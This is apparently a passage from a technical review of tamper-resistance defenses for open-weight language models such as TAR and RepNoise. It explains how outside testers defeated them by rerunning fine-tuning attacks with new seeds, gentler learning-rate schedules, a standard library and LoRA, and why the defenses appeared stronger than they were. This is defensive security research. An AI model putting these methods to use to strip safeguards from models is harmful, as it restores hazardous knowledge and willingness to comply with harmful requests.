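On Llama-3-8B, MLAC's negated cross-entropy had hindered the simulated attacker only in the first few steps, even with a cap on the loss. This is an early case of a defense fitting the simulation. The defender's objective is an average over points along the attack, so a spike in the loss at the beginning raises the average even if the attacker then recovers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the defender measures 16 points, that the attacker's loss would be 2 at all of them without a defense, and that training pushes the first four up to the cap of 11.76. The average rises from 2 to 4.4, but the attacker still finishes with a loss of 2 and a working model.

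TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H(p) = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of one token and reaches its maximum, which is also the value of the cap, if all tokens are equally likely. Tamirisa and colleagues say they chose entropy to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value, whereas the old objective only raised its starting point. With the new loss, entropy eventually came close to its maximum at every step of the simulated attack.

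The TAR paper reports this difference but does not test its cause. The cap can't fully explain it, since both losses have the same upper limit. One possible reason is the straight-through gradient. For negated cross-entropy, that gradient is the attacker's gradient with the sign reversed, except that it is computed on a different batch of text. The defender therefore moves the starting weights to where the attacker's loss is higher, and the attacker may need only a few ordinary steps to lower it again. The entropy gradient is not a reversed copy of the attacker's gradient.

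Maximizing entropy is closely related to SOPHON's uniform loss, but SOPHON-AR used inverse cross-entropy. Some of TAR's advantage over SOPHON-AR may therefore come from its loss rather than the rest of the method.

The new loss removed the loophole within the 64 simulated steps but does not constrain what happens afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues tested those later steps with a 1,000-step attack on the biology model. Entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times the simulated length. The attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 and stopped falling after 200 steps. At a loss of 7, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100, so the attacked model was still nearly useless. The same attack on a model defended by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, reduced the loss to a level associated with recovered knowledge in under 20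 steps. In this test at least, protection lasted far beyond the simulated steps, and they found that longer simulated attacks made it last longer.

### Six simulated attackers and 26 test attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model's weights instead of its inputs. How far such training generalizes depends on which attackers it includes. The table compares the training and test attackers for biology, with the number of test attackers in parentheses.

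| Setting | Six simulated attackers | 26 test attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pile forget set; Camel forget set; retain set followed by Pile forget set | Pile forget set (20); retain set only (2); new forget set (2); Pile forget set followed by retain set (2) |
| Length | 64 steps | 500 steps (26) |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW (20); Adadelta (2); Schedule-Free AdamW (2); Nesterov (2) |
| Learning rate | 0.00002, 0.00004 | 0.00002 (12); 0.00004 (12); 0.000002 (2) |
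| Schedule | No warm-up | No warm-up (21); 30-step warm-up (3); SGDR (2) |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 (22); 32 (2); 128 (2) |
| Weights trained | All | All (24); LoRA (2) |

The researchers took passages on cell biology from the Pile, a large collection of text. Camel is another biology dataset. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also pulls the weights slightly towards zero. Schedule-Free AdamW averages weights over the run so that it needs no learning-rate schedule. SGDR is a schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then resets it to its starting value.

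TAR's simulated attackers use three data recipes and two learning rates, with all other settings fixed. SOPHON drew its attackers from 50 combinations of settings. TAR's test attackers are much more varied than its simulated ones, but they mostly vary one setting at a time. Two differ from a simulated attacker only in length. Of the other 24, only one changes more than one setting besides length.

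The test was also not fully independent of the defense's design. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of the test attackers early, then added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. In response to one such attack, they added the simulated attackers that switch datasets partway through. The test attackers that switch datasets do so in the opposite order, but the defense was still partly prepared for them.

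### Average results

The table shows accuracy in percent, with attack results averaged over all the test attackers. The researchers used 26 attackers for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, two subjects for which they had no new forget set of equal quality. They ran each attack with three seeds. Among the four defenses they tested that do not simulate an attacker, LLMU had the lowest average accuracy after attack.

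| Subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
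| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These results were much better than any earlier method had achieved on a language model that remained usable. Simulating attacks clearly mattered. Another model, trained to maximize entropy on the biology forget set without any simulated attacks, scored 65.8% after the same attacks.

General accuracy fell by 12.6 points for biology and by an average of 10.6 over the three subjects. Most of the loss in biology came from random mapping, which had already lowered MMLU to 59.7% before tamper-resistance training began. A defender can keep more general accuracy by accepting less resistance. With λ_TR set to 1 instead of 4, the biology model kept 62.5% on MMLU and scored 39.9% on WMDP after attack. Compared with that setting, a λ_TR of 4 lowered MMLU by 7.8 points and WMDP accuracy after attack by 4.7 points.

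### Which attackers got through

Hardly any of the attacks produced a biology score close to the 35.2% average. The next table gives the WMDP biology score after each attack, next to the score for RMU, an unlearning method published with the WMDP test. Each cell has two figures, for learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004, except in the row for the lower learning rate, where they are for attacks without and with warm-up.

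| Difference from the simulated attackers, besides length | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25, 25 | 65, 57 |
| Retain set only | 24, 24 | 68, 60 |
| New forget set | 24, 24 | 71, 70 |
| Forget set followed by retain set | 30, 28 | 66, 54 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 25, 28 | 68, 64 |
| Nesterov | 24, 25 | 70, 70 |
| 30-step warm-up | 25, 25 | 62, 60 |
| Batch size 32 | 25, 28 | 65, 55 |
| Batch size 128 | 26, 24 | 65, 61 |
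| Adadelta | 43, 44 | 58, 68 |
| SGDR schedule | 53, 52 | 65, 64 |
| Lower learning rate | 60, 61 | 66, 67 |
| LoRA | 68, 62 | 70, 69 |

Eighteen of the 26 attackers got no further than 30%, and those 18 averaged about 25.5%. This is real evidence of generalization, because all 18 trained for nearly eight times as long as the simulated attackers, and some used an optimizer or batch size the defender had never simulated. The results with the new forget set are particularly good evidence. This set was the text collection published for unlearning WMDP's biology knowledge, and it had nearly 600,000 samples, compared with about 7,600 in the Pile forget set. Fine-tuning on it restored the RMU model almost completely but did nothing for attackers of the TAR model. The Nesterov attacks were serious too, since they brought the RMU model back to 70%.

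The other eight attackers averaged about 55%. Against the more successful of the two LoRA attacks, TAR's score was only two points below RMU's. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's robustness to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates varied, and said this showed how sensitive the method is to the attackers sampled in training. They expected that future work could easily fix the problem, because adding a simulated attacker had already fixed one weakness.

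The test may understate the weakness to LoRA, because the LoRA attackers used the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines later found that LoRA works best at rates about ten times higher. The attack's success at a lower learning rate is more surprising. At a tenth of the lowest simulated rate, each step changes the weights less, so one might expect a defense that withstands larger steps to withstand smaller ones.

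All four successful kinds of attack changed how training updates the weights, through the optimizer, the learning rate, its schedule, or the choice of which weights to train. Changing only the data never got an attacker above 30%. Fallah and colleagues proved a bound that covers only changes in the data, so it doesn't cover the attacks that succeeded here.

The results also give a rough estimate of TAR's gaps. The paper reports no WMDP scores after the simulated attacks themselves, but two test attackers differ from them only in length, and those score 25%. If the simulated attacks scored the same, the shift gap is about 10 points. The best attack scored 68%, so the worst-case gap is at least 33 points. Together the two gaps cover nearly all of the 45 points between guessing and the undefended model. The shift gap depends heavily on how many attackers of each kind the testers include. Two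 of the 26 used LoRA, and if half had, the average score would be about 49% instead of 35%.

The chemistry and cybersecurity models held up better. The strongest attacks raised the chemistry score to 38% (LoRA and one dataset-switching attack) and the cybersecurity score to 36% (LoRA and SGDR). But undefended models score below 50% on these subjects, so these attacks still recovered more than half of the possible gain. The lower learning rate recovered very little in either subject, even though the defender had not simulated it. TAR therefore does not always produce models with the biology model's vulnerability to small steps.

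### A model that breaks under attack

Attacks that failed to recover the hazardous knowledge also seem to have destroyed most of the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues say that whenever the WMDP score stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. In preliminary experiments, models with the older defenses mostly kept their general accuracy. The researchers consider the loss of accuracy under TAR acceptable because keeping the model working is the attacker's job.

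TAR appears to protect the knowledge largely by making fine-tuning destructive. A version trained without random mapping scored 47.3% on the biology questions before any attack and an average of 35.5% afterwards, so the typical attack left the model worse at answering them. Adding random mapping lowered the score before any attack but barely changed the average afterwards, which was 35.2%.

A safeguard of this kind could also hurt honest users. To test that, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. So ordinary customization is possible, at least in this case. But the researchers warn that a user whose data includes forget-set material could end up with a model that performs poorly.

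Fine-tuning on harmless data at an ordinary learning rate may also break the model. The economics test used a learning rate of 0.000002, the same low rate at which attackers recovered 60% or more on the biology questions. Two of the test attackers trained only on harmless biology text, at rates 10 and 20 times higher, and their models scored 24% on WMDP. The researchers' remark implies that general accuracy collapsed in those runs as well.

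### Refusing harmful requests

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to make a model keep declining harmful requests after an attack. The simulated attackers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful answers for 64 steps, with three learning rates. Entropy would make no sense as a target here, because a refusal has to be a coherent reply. The outer loop instead used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which falls as a preferred answer (here, a refusal) becomes more likely relative to a rejected one (a harmful answer).

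After 100 rounds, the model rated the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly all pairs at every point along the simulated attack.

The test results were much weaker. Five attackers each fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on 541 conversations from a dataset that TAR had not used. Afterwards, HarmBench jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same attacks. The success rates against three other defenses were between 74.5% and 84.8%, although two of those defenses protected different base models.

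TAR also made the model worse before any fine-tuning attack. Jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, the score dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

The refusal attackers were in some ways closer to the simulation than the biology attackers. They all used AdamW and trained all the weights, their learning rates were within the simulated range, and at the batch sizes given, four of the five ran for about 170 steps. They differed from the simulation mainly in using different data, smaller batches and more steps. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since rating a refusal above one particular harmful answer is easier than refusing a jailbreak prompt. But new data may also matter more for refusal than for biology, where an entirely new forget set did not help the attackers.

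## December 2024 to early 2025: outside tests and TAR's revised claims

In the first version of the TAR paper, posted in August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. That December, Qi and colleagues published tests in which some of TAR's own test attacks recovered most of the suppressed biology knowledge after a few repeats. TAR's developers then found a software fault that had made their tests too easy, and they narrowed their claims in a revised paper, which lowered the limit to 500 steps.

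### Five runs of the same attack

The testers worked at Princeton and Google, and one of them was Henderson, MLAC's lead author. They chose TAR and another defense, RepNoise, because the developers of both had clearly defined the attacker and what would count as failure, and they kept to those definitions in their tests. Someone who has a model's weights can also delete or edit parts of the network, but TAR's developers had considered only fine-tuning, so the testers used only fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues compare such limits to the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

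The outside testers could test only TAR's biology safeguard, because biology was the only subject for which the developers had released defended Llama weights. The main tests used a second set of these weights, from October 2024. The retain set for the first version had mistakenly included biology texts, and that version still answered many of the biology questions when the testers changed the prompt format.

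For the first experiment, they took three attacks from TAR's own test set, kept the original code and settings, and ran each attack five times for 1,000 steps. The runs of each attack differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those results all fell within the range of the new runs, so the original measurements were probably accurate for the orders they used. But the best run of each attack scored over 60%, not far below the roughly 70% that an undefended model scores. Lucky guessing can't explain scores this high, because a model that guesses on all 1,273 biology questions will nearly always score between 22% and 28%.

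Qi and colleagues show the spread of the scores but don't give a success rate. Still, success was probably not rare. Suppose each run had a 10% chance of passing 60%. All three sets of five runs would then contain at least one success only about 7% of the time:

(1 − 0.9⁵)³ ≈ 0.07

With a 20% chance per run, this would happen about 30% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the three attacks were equally likely to succeed.

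Repeating a failed run takes little compute. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five on average, and can use test questions to see which one worked. The testers estimate that each of these attacks took at most about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations for the eight-billion-parameter model, by the usual rule of thumb. Five runs therefore use less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute. TAR's threat model excluded only attackers who would use a significant fraction of that compute, so it included those who try again after a failed run.

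### New software, a new schedule and LoRA

TAR's developers had written their own program for the test attacks. When Qi and colleagues ran the attacks with a widely used training library instead, they generally succeeded more often and their results varied less from run to run.

The software matters because if it trains badly for a reason unrelated to the safeguard, the hazardous knowledge stays hidden and a weak attack looks like a strong defense. A popular library is less likely to have such problems because thousands of people have used and corrected it. It is also what an attacker would probably use.

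Changing the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect. The testers raised the learning rate more gradually at the start of the attack and lowered it towards the end. The attack had sometimes failed under TAR's own program, but with this change it reliably recovered most of the knowledge, with no noticeable increase in computation. The testers tried this because they had seen that the first steps of fine-tuning a TAR model produced very large gradients.

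TAR's developers had already tested attacks with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, but theirs was shorter. This is the worst-case gap described earlier, because testing one value of a setting provides little evidence about the others, and an attacker who has studied the defense won't choose among them at random.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already said in the first version of their paper that TAR was not robust to LoRA fine-tuning, and the outside tests confirmed it. Qi and colleagues object that the developers left this out of their main claims about security. They argue that if an attacker can use LoRA, the defense has failed, however well it resists full fine-tuning. LoRA also took about a fifth less computation than the same attack on all the weights, so an attacker loses nothing by choosing it.

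TAR still hindered some attackers. Two of the original attacks often failed when the testers ran them with the original program, and the testers accept that such defenses may make attacks harder in some cases. The extra effort seems to have been small, perhaps a handful of additional runs or one better-chosen setting.

### Damage to other abilities

TAR's developers had relied mainly on MMLU to measure how much the safeguard harmed the model's performance. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests and found much more damage. The table gives scores in percent for the ordinary Llama model and for the October weights before any attack. Where a small change in the prompt format affected the results, the table gives each model's score with the format that suited it best.

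| Test | Ordinary model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |

The damage probably didn't show up on MMLU because a model can answer it without writing anything. The test program only checks which of four letters the model rates as most likely. The other three tests require a written answer, and the TAR model often produced gibberish, even when the testers asked it what microbiology was.

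The model also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 such requests, it complied with 32.2%, compared with 22.2% for the ordinary model. The safeguard's partial resistance therefore came with greater drawbacks than the original figures suggested.

### RepNoise fails in the same way

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to stop fine-tuning from making a chat model answer harmful questions. The defender trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. This training doesn't simulate an attacker. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they warned that high learning rates could break the defense.

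The original test program used the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results when they kept that order. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three original learning rates, the most successful attack run made the defended model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they used the standard training library, the attacks worked more consistently and the defense made little difference.

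The original tests had other problems. The attack program trained the model partly on padding, the filler that extends short texts to match longer ones. About 75% of the test set also appeared in the data used to train and attack the defense. Qi and colleagues therefore built new attack data and 699 new test questions with no overlap, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

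RepNoise doesn't train against simulated attackers, so it can't have overfitted to them. A defense that survives its developers' tests and then fails with a new random seed may have been tested against too few attacks. TAR's failure in the same kind of test therefore isn't enough to show that meta-learning was at fault. Showing that would require some sign that TAR resisted the attacks it had trained on better than similar ones it hadn't, and a bug in its software provided one.

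### The fault in the data order

Qi and colleagues had to work around a problem in TAR's code before their seeds could have any effect. The code was supposed to shuffle the training examples, but it passed them to a library that spreads the work over several processors. That library could replace the random order with a fixed one or reset the user's seed to a default. They solved this by shuffling the dataset before the library received it.

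Tamirisa and colleagues found that the problem had affected their own evaluation. Their test attackers had processed the data only in orders that were also used to train the defense.

This could matter because a test attack might repeat a simulated one. The attackers' share of the Pile forget set contains 6,046 examples, and a simulated attack of 64 steps with 64 examples per step uses 4,096 of them, about two thirds. If a test attacker has the same settings and takes the examples in the same order, its first 64 batches are identical to those of a simulated attack. The defender has already adjusted the weights to make that sequence of batches fail, so the attacker does nothing new until step 65.

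With the fault corrected, TAR resisted attacks consistently up to about 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied from run to run. The next table compares the two groups' WMDP biology scores, in percent, for the three attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated.

| Difference from the simulated attackers | First TAR paper, 1,000 steps | Best of five new runs, 1,000 steps | Revised TAR paper, 500 steps |
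|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | about 45 | over 60 | 25 |
| Length and smaller batches | about 25 | over 60 | 25 |
| Length and a short warm-up | about 25 | over 60 | 25 |

The results at 500 steps are fairly reliable for attacks of this kind. If each score in the revised test is the mean of three seeds, none of the 54 runs behind the 18 failed biology attacks can have scored much above 40%. If all the runs were equally likely to succeed, the true success rate is probably below 6%.

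The revised test also seems to have used the same weights as the outside tests. Tamirisa and colleagues' revised paper gives the biology model a score of 28.1% before any attack, compared with 24.0% in the first version. Qi and colleagues measured the same scores, 28.1% for the October weights and 24.0% for the earlier ones. The developers had probably corrected the test without training a new model, in which case the existing model's good results at 500 steps came from data orders that were new to it.

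Scores rose above 60% only when the attacks combined new data orders with 1,000 steps. With new orders, all three attacks failed at 500 steps. With the old orders, two failed at 1,000 steps and one partly succeeded. The sampling gap for data order was therefore small in short attacks and large in long ones. It is odd that the order of the examples mattered so late, since the simulated attacks ended at step 64. Perhaps a familiar opening damages the model so badly that even 1,000 steps can't repair it, while an unfamiliar one does less damage.

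### How the claims changed

Tamirisa and colleagues shortened all the test attacks to 500 steps and dropped the two longest. The table compares the two versions of the paper.

| | First version, August 2024 | Revised version, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered by the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | About 500 steps |
| Biology test attackers | 28 | 26 |
| Length of their attacks | 1,000 steps (26), 5,000 steps (2) | 500 steps (26) |
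| Average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average chemistry score after attack | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Average cybersecurity score after attack | 29.5% | 28.6% |

TAR's abstract had said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the revised version says hundreds. The average scores hardly reflect this large change. The biology average rose by four points and the other two fell slightly. The old and new averages are not comparable, because the revised attacks are at most half as long.

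The narrower claim still has some value, since the older defenses mostly failed within 500 steps. But 500 steps is a low limit for a safeguard on a model that people can download and keep. Running the same attack for twice as long takes twice the compute, which is still very little.

### Leakage from the simulated attackers to the test

In ordinary machine learning, leakage means that information about the test gets into training, for example when some test questions are also training examples. This makes the model look better than it is. For a defense like TAR, each training example is a whole attack, with a dataset, an order, an optimizer and other settings, and any of these can leak separately.

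TAR's developers used held-out text and a new forget set to guard against the usual kind of data leakage, but neither could reveal that the test attackers were repeating data orders from training.

Some information about the tests also leaked through the design of the defense, when the developers added simulated attackers to counter a test attack that switched datasets. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that this attack restored the biology score to 63.9% before the change but reached only 24.7% after it. The average over all 28 attackers fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. These figures come from tests with the faulty data order, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

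Once developers have used an attack to improve a defense, they can't use that attack to measure how the defense handles attackers it has never met. That measurement requires test attackers chosen after the weights are final, preferably by other people with their own software, as Qi and colleagues did. Developers are still right to fix a weakness once someone has found it, because ignoring it would mean releasing a worse model.

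Leakage doesn't explain all of TAR's failures. No simulated attacker used LoRA, and LoRA attacks succeeded in both the first and revised versions of the paper. The leak hid TAR's weakness to attackers who closely resembled the simulated ones. Its weakness to other kinds of attackers was visible from the start, but the developers reported it as part of an average.

### Why the average misled

Of the 26 attackers in the revised biology test, 20 train on the Pile forget set alone, and only two use LoRA. Take an invented example with the same proportions. Twenty-four attacks leave the model at 32%, and the two LoRA attacks bring it to 65%. The average is

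(24 × 32 + 2 × 65) / 26 ≈ 34.5

None of the attacks ended near 34.5%, a figure less than ten points above guessing that could suggest the safeguard nearly works. Many attackers would try LoRA first, because it is popular and needs little compute.

The average can also make the less useful improvement look better. If the developer fixes the LoRA weakness, so that those attacks also end at 32%, the average falls by 2.5 points. If the developer instead leaves that weakness alone and lowers the other 24 scores from 32% to 29%, the average falls by 2.8 points. The second defense looks better, although an attacker with LoRA still gets 65%.

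Qi and colleagues point out that the attacks come in clusters and that a proper statistical summary should allow for this. Twenty variations on fine-tuning with one dataset are not independent pieces of evidence. But the result depends on how the clusters are defined. If TAR's four data recipes count equally, its revised biology scores average about 29%, which suggests the defense succeeded. The average rises to the 49% calculated earlier if full fine-tuning and LoRA count equally, which suggests it failed.

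An average makes more sense if a developer wants to know how often ordinary users would remove a safeguard by accident while customizing a model. The average should then weight each kind of fine-tuning by how many people use it, which would surely give LoRA more weight than two places in 26.

For claims about deliberate attackers, Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst result. But that result can get worse as testers try more attacks, so a team that runs 100 attacks will tend to report a weaker defense than a team that runs five, even on the same model. Worst-case scores from different papers are comparable only if the testers report how many runs they made and how hard they searched for stronger attacks.

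## Why small changes in the attack defeated the defense

Many of the attacks that broke TAR differed from failed ones only in how training moved the weights, for example by taking smaller steps, starting more gently or using LoRA. There are three main explanations. TAR may put the model in a sharp region, where the loss curves so steeply that ordinary training steps overshoot. It may obfuscate gradients, making them useless or misleading without removing the knowledge they would help to recover. Or its developers may have simulated too few kinds of attacker. All three could be true at once, because sharpness and obfuscation are ways for a model to resist an attack, and the choice of simulated attackers would determine which attacks it resists.

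### Overshooting in a sharp region

Suppose again that a model has only one weight, at distance x from the value that restores the blocked knowledge, and that the attacker's loss is the parabola (c/2)x², where c is the curvature. Each step at learning rate α then multiplies x by (1 − αc).

If c is 30, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the error by −2 at each step. The weight overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side, and after ten steps the error is 1,024 times as large as at the start. A learning rate of 0.05 multiplies the error by −0.5, so after ten steps only about a thousandth of it is left. Halving the learning rate lets a failing attack recover the knowledge quickly, although the weight starts the same distance from the minimum in both cases.

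The attack diverges whenever α is above 2/c. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for any bowl-shaped loss, with c as the largest curvature. To block both learning rates in the example, a defender needs a curvature above 40. A curvature of 50 would block both, but an attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 would then halve the error at every step. Whatever curvature the defender chooses, a small enough learning rate works.

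If TAR relies on a sharp region, smaller steps should succeed where larger ones fail. This happened in biology, where attacks at a tenth of the lowest simulated learning rate raised the WMDP score to 60% or more, while most attacks at the simulated rates left it near 25%.

AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. A simulated attack of 64 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 can therefore move a weight by up to about 0.0013, and the successful attack, with 500 steps at 0.000002, could move it by up to about 0.001. The attack succeeded without moving the weights further from their released values than a simulated attack could. This suggests that the size of the steps, or the path they took, mattered more than reaching a region TAR had never trained on.

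This explanation fits the chemistry and cybersecurity models less well, because the lower learning rate recovered very little from either. Their loss may curve so steeply that even the smaller steps were too large, or they may resist the attack in some other way.

### The loss spike in TAR's first steps

Qi and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for a sharp region. They found that in two attacks that often failed against TAR, the loss shot up in the first few steps, when the gradients were also extremely large. With the more gradual schedule that made their attack reliable, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

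Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which break the model. Gradient sizes and loss curves do not measure curvature, however. Their new schedule also changed both the beginning and the end of the attack, though the timing of the spike makes the beginning the more likely cause.

A large gradient can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks used AdamW, which largely cancels out the gradient's size. On the first step, each weight moves by about the learning rate whether its gradient is large or small. So if the first steps caused the damage, steps of ordinary size must have raised the loss a lot, as one would expect in a sharp region.

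The large gradients may slow the attack long after they occur. AdamW divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes, and with the usual settings a spike takes about a thousand steps to fade from that average. If the first gradient were 1,000 times as large as each later one, the attack's updates would be about a hundredth of their normal size at step 100 and still only about a twenty-fourth at step 1,000. The attack would first break the model and then repair it very slowly. This is speculative, but it would help explain why some attacks stayed stuck for hundreds of steps.

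Starting with small steps helps only if the model leaves the sharply curved region before the learning rate reaches its full value. Otherwise, the larger steps would overshoot. Small early steps may also partly explain why LoRA works so well against TAR, since one of LoRA's two added matrices starts at zero and its first steps hardly change the model. But the short warm-up in TAR's own tests made no difference at 500 steps, so the period of small steps may have to be longer than that warm-up.

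### Steep in one direction, flat in another

Real models have billions of weights, and their loss curves more in some directions than in others. Two weights are enough to show why this matters. Let the attacker's loss be

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

This is a narrow valley with steep sides in the x direction and a nearly flat floor in the y direction. Its condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, is 100. The steep direction limits the learning rate to less than 0.02. At 0.01, the attack removes the error in x in one step, but the error in y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1, a learning rate of 1 would finish the attack in one step.

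When the condition number is high, the attacker can no longer succeed by lowering the learning rate, as in the one-dimensional example. At a rate of 0.001, the error in y would take about 4,600 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Several researchers have tried to build defenses on high condition numbers.

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) use the condition number to define what it means for a model to resist fine-tuning. They study an attacker who keeps a model's features fixed and trains only a linear final layer on top of them. The model counts as immunized if its features make the condition number much higher for the harmful task but no higher for the original one, and it still performs well on the original task. They prove that no set of features can make one task hard and keep the other easy if the two datasets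 have the same main directions of variation in the same order. They also report that their method works on two types of deep image network, which the theory does not cover.

Their argument relies on a standard result for bowl-shaped losses. With a condition number of κ and a suitable fixed learning rate, the squared distance to the minimum is multiplied by at most (1 − 1/κ) at each step. Nguyen and colleagues object that this guarantees only a minimum speed, and an attack can go much faster. In the valley, starting from (1, 1), the first step cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, a drop of about 99%, even though the condition number is 100. That one step is enough for an attacker who needs to reach the minimum only in the x direction.

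Nguyen and colleagues therefore also aim to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that the attacker's gradient starts small. Their method, BECON, penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one small simulated step, and separately tries to raise the condition number. They tested both parts on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Without a defense, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

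BECON did less well against attackers who trained only on harmful examples and chose their own settings. After five passes through the data, 1% of the answers were harmful, but this rose to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. Five passes at five times the learning rate made 34% of the answers harmful. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Defenses that rely on flatness therefore fail against larger steps and longer runs, which is the opposite weakness to that of defenses that rely on sharpness.

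*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, a method that greatly enlarges the main singular values of a few weight matrices. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches its input in a particular direction. SpecDef also adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output, so the model behaves as before but its loss curves far more sharply. This is meant to push the highest learning rate at which training is stable below the point where training has any effect. Many language models learn nothing at rates under about 0.000001, so an attacker can't keep lowering the rate indefinitely.

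With a factor of 10,000, the defense stopped every attack on a Llama model at five learning rates, because the fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps. But the method blocks harmless fine-tuning just as thoroughly. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by making the model larger. In a test on a small model, undoing it took four to ten times as many parameters. They recommend such methods for preventing accidents but rule them out as security against determined attackers.

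### Is TAR sharp or flat?

Rosati and colleagues also looked for unusually sharp loss curvature in models defended with TAR and several other methods. They had proved that large singular values in the weight matrices can force such curvature. The defended models' singular values were almost the same as the original model's, so the researchers concluded that these defenses don't work by increasing curvature.

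This evidence is limited because their bound shows only that large singular values can guarantee high curvature. The loss could still have high curvature when the singular values are ordinary, because curvature also depends on the model's activations and on how the layers combine, and TAR's training could change both.

They think a better explanation is that the defended model's harmful loss hardly changes in the directions that matter to the attacker, while steep directions elsewhere limit the learning rate. If so, a higher learning rate should help the attacker, and in their tests it did. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a TAR model scored only 31% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at ten times that rate, it did so after about 66.

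Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far each weight can have moved. For the TAR model, this limit was between 0.0006 and 0.0007 in each of the three successful attacks at rates up to 0.00001, but only about 0.0005 in the failed attack. For the undefended model, it was 0.0002 or less. So the attackers seem to have needed to move the weights three or four times as far as they would have without TAR, as one would expect if the loss were flat around the model's starting weights.

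These results can be reconciled with the TAR paper's own tests. The slow attack that succeeded in those tests could cover a distance of 0.001, which would have been enough to cross the flat region. The faster attacks could go much further, but their steps may have been too large for the steep directions. If so, a successful attack would need to go far enough in small enough steps.

One result doesn't fit. Rosati and colleagues' attack also succeeded in about 66 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks at 0.00002 and 0.00004 mostly failed even after 500 steps. A difference in data, software or even the model could explain this. Rosati and colleagues describe their models as versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the main results but Llama-3-8B in the appendix, so the two groups may not have tested the same weights.

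TAR also behaved differently from the other defenses when Rosati and colleagues changed the attack. They slightly increased the curvature of each defended model's loss, which should help an attacker stuck where the loss is flat. Attacks on all seven models became faster, but only the TAR model broke down in some of the runs. They then tried AdaHessian, an optimizer that adapts its steps to the curvature. It mostly worked against five other defenses, but every run against TAR diverged, at all three learning rates. Flat directions may therefore explain most of these defenses well but TAR only in part.

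### Obfuscated gradients

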